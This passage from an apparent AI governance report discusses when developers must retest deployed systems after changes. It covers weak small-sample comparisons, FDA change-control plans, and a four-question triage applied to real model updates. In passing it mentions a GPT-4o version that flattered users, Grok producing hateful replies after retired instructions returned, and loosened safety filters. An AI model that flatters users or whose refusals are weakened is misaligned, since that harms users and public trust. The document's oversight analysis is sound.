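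Comparing scores provides the weakest support, because a developer can truthfully report no significant decline after running a test too small to find one. With 200 tasks per version, a test would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%. Lee and colleagues set a stricter requirement for a different situation, in which nobody knows the right answers. The developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Applying that requirement to updates would remove the incentive to run small tests.

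Lee and colleagues' worked example shows how little a small comparison can prove. In the trial, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 artificial bids, reviews by a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for reviews by two people. Lee and colleagues describe the new arrangement as no worse and slightly better. If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than one of the 200 bids, which is no evidence of an improvement.

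### Approving changes in advance: US medical devices

A December 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the maker will test and introduce each one and what results are needed to go ahead, and assess the benefits and risks. The August 2025 version recommends the same contents.

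For example, a maker of software that examines photographs of skin lesions might plan to support a new brand of camera. The plan could require the software to reach a certain accuracy on photographs from that camera. If it does, the maker releases the update and records it. If it doesn't, the maker probably needs a new application before releasing the update. A change that the plan doesn't mention follows the ordinary rules. A maker that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

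The FDA wants plans to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For software that updates itself, it suggests that makers limit what the updates may alter, which is close to declaring a tested range. The law also guards against gradual drift in the FDA approval route where makers show that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans in all three of its main approval routes.

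Several differences limit what AI developers can borrow from change plans for medical devices. Planned changes to a device have to stay within its stated purpose, but a general chatbot has no such boundary, and giving it a browser or a terminal can create uses that nobody listed. A skin-lesion program can be measured by its accuracy, and few people try to trick it, whereas people who try to get past a chatbot's filters adapt to them. Many of the changes in these plans also involve retraining, so the plans aren't designed mainly for changes that leave the weights alone.

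The FDA also reviews each plan before the maker uses it. Under the rules for AI described earlier, developers mostly choose their own triggers for new assessments. A developer that declared its own tested range could make it too wide. Outsiders could check for this if the developer published the range and the tests that support it.

### Four questions for sorting changes

A developer can combine these ideas by asking four questions about each change:

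1. Is the new configuration outside the tested range?
2. Does the change give the system more power to act?
3. Does it weaken a safeguard?
4. Could the developer undo the harm if something went wrong?

The quick check is enough for a configuration inside the range, even if the change adds a tool, because the assessment already covered that tool. Outside the range, a change that neither adds power nor weakens a safeguard goes through regression tests and a gradual release. A change that does either needs tests of the affected risk before release. Those tests can be short if the developer could undo the harm. Otherwise, the developer should fully reassess every risk the change affects.

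The table applies the questions to one invented case and five real ones. The companies did not publish a tested range, so the answers in the second column are partly guesses.

| Change | Outside the range? | More power to act? | Weaker safeguard? | Harm reversible? | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token limit raised to 10 million, after tests at 50 million (invented) | No | Yes | No | Not always | Quick check |
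| Limit on the length of Claude Code's answers, April 2026 | Probably | No | No | Mostly | Regression tests, gradual release |
| Stricter cybersecurity filter for Fable 5, July 2026 | Yes | No | Not by design | Not always | Regression tests that include earlier jailbreaks |
| End of automatic switching for free ChatGPT users, December 2025 | Partly | No | Possibly, for people in distress | Not always | Reassess how the new default handles distress, before release |
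| Looser biology filter for Fable 5, August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reassess biological risk and attack the new filter, before release |
| Internet access for Codex, June 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes, it opens a sealed environment | No, once someone steals code | Reassess the agent's security risks, before release |

A reassessment can still be narrow. OpenAI would not have needed to repeat its biology tests before changing the routing for free users, and Anthropic could have reused the results of its capability tests on the unfiltered model when loosening Fable 5's biology filter.

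### When the questions give the wrong answer

The questions would not have worked for xAI's code update of 7 July 2025, which brought back Grok's retired instructions. Someone sorting this change by its description would have seen routine maintenance, with no new tool or filter and no edit to the prompt on file, and would have given it a quick check.

That check might have revealed the old lines in the text reaching the model. But a reader could easily have taken them for matters of style and answered "no" to the question about safeguards. The change would then have gone on to regression tests and a gradual release. The tests would probably have missed the danger unless they included hostile threads, and even a small release would have made some of the hateful replies public.

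A developer can easily tell whether a filter change affects safeguards, because it can see that it has raised a threshold or permitted a new subject. But a sentence in a prompt can weaken a model's refusals without mentioning them, so the developer has to measure refusals on realistic input before deciding whether a prompt edit affects safeguards, especially if the system posts in public.

Following the questions can also make a developer too cautious. If OpenAI had applied them to its emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt, it would have run regression tests and released the edit gradually, and a release to 1% of users would have left the other 99% with the flattering model. Urgent repairs need an exception that requires the developer to ask only whether the new configuration is likely to be safer than the one already doing harm.
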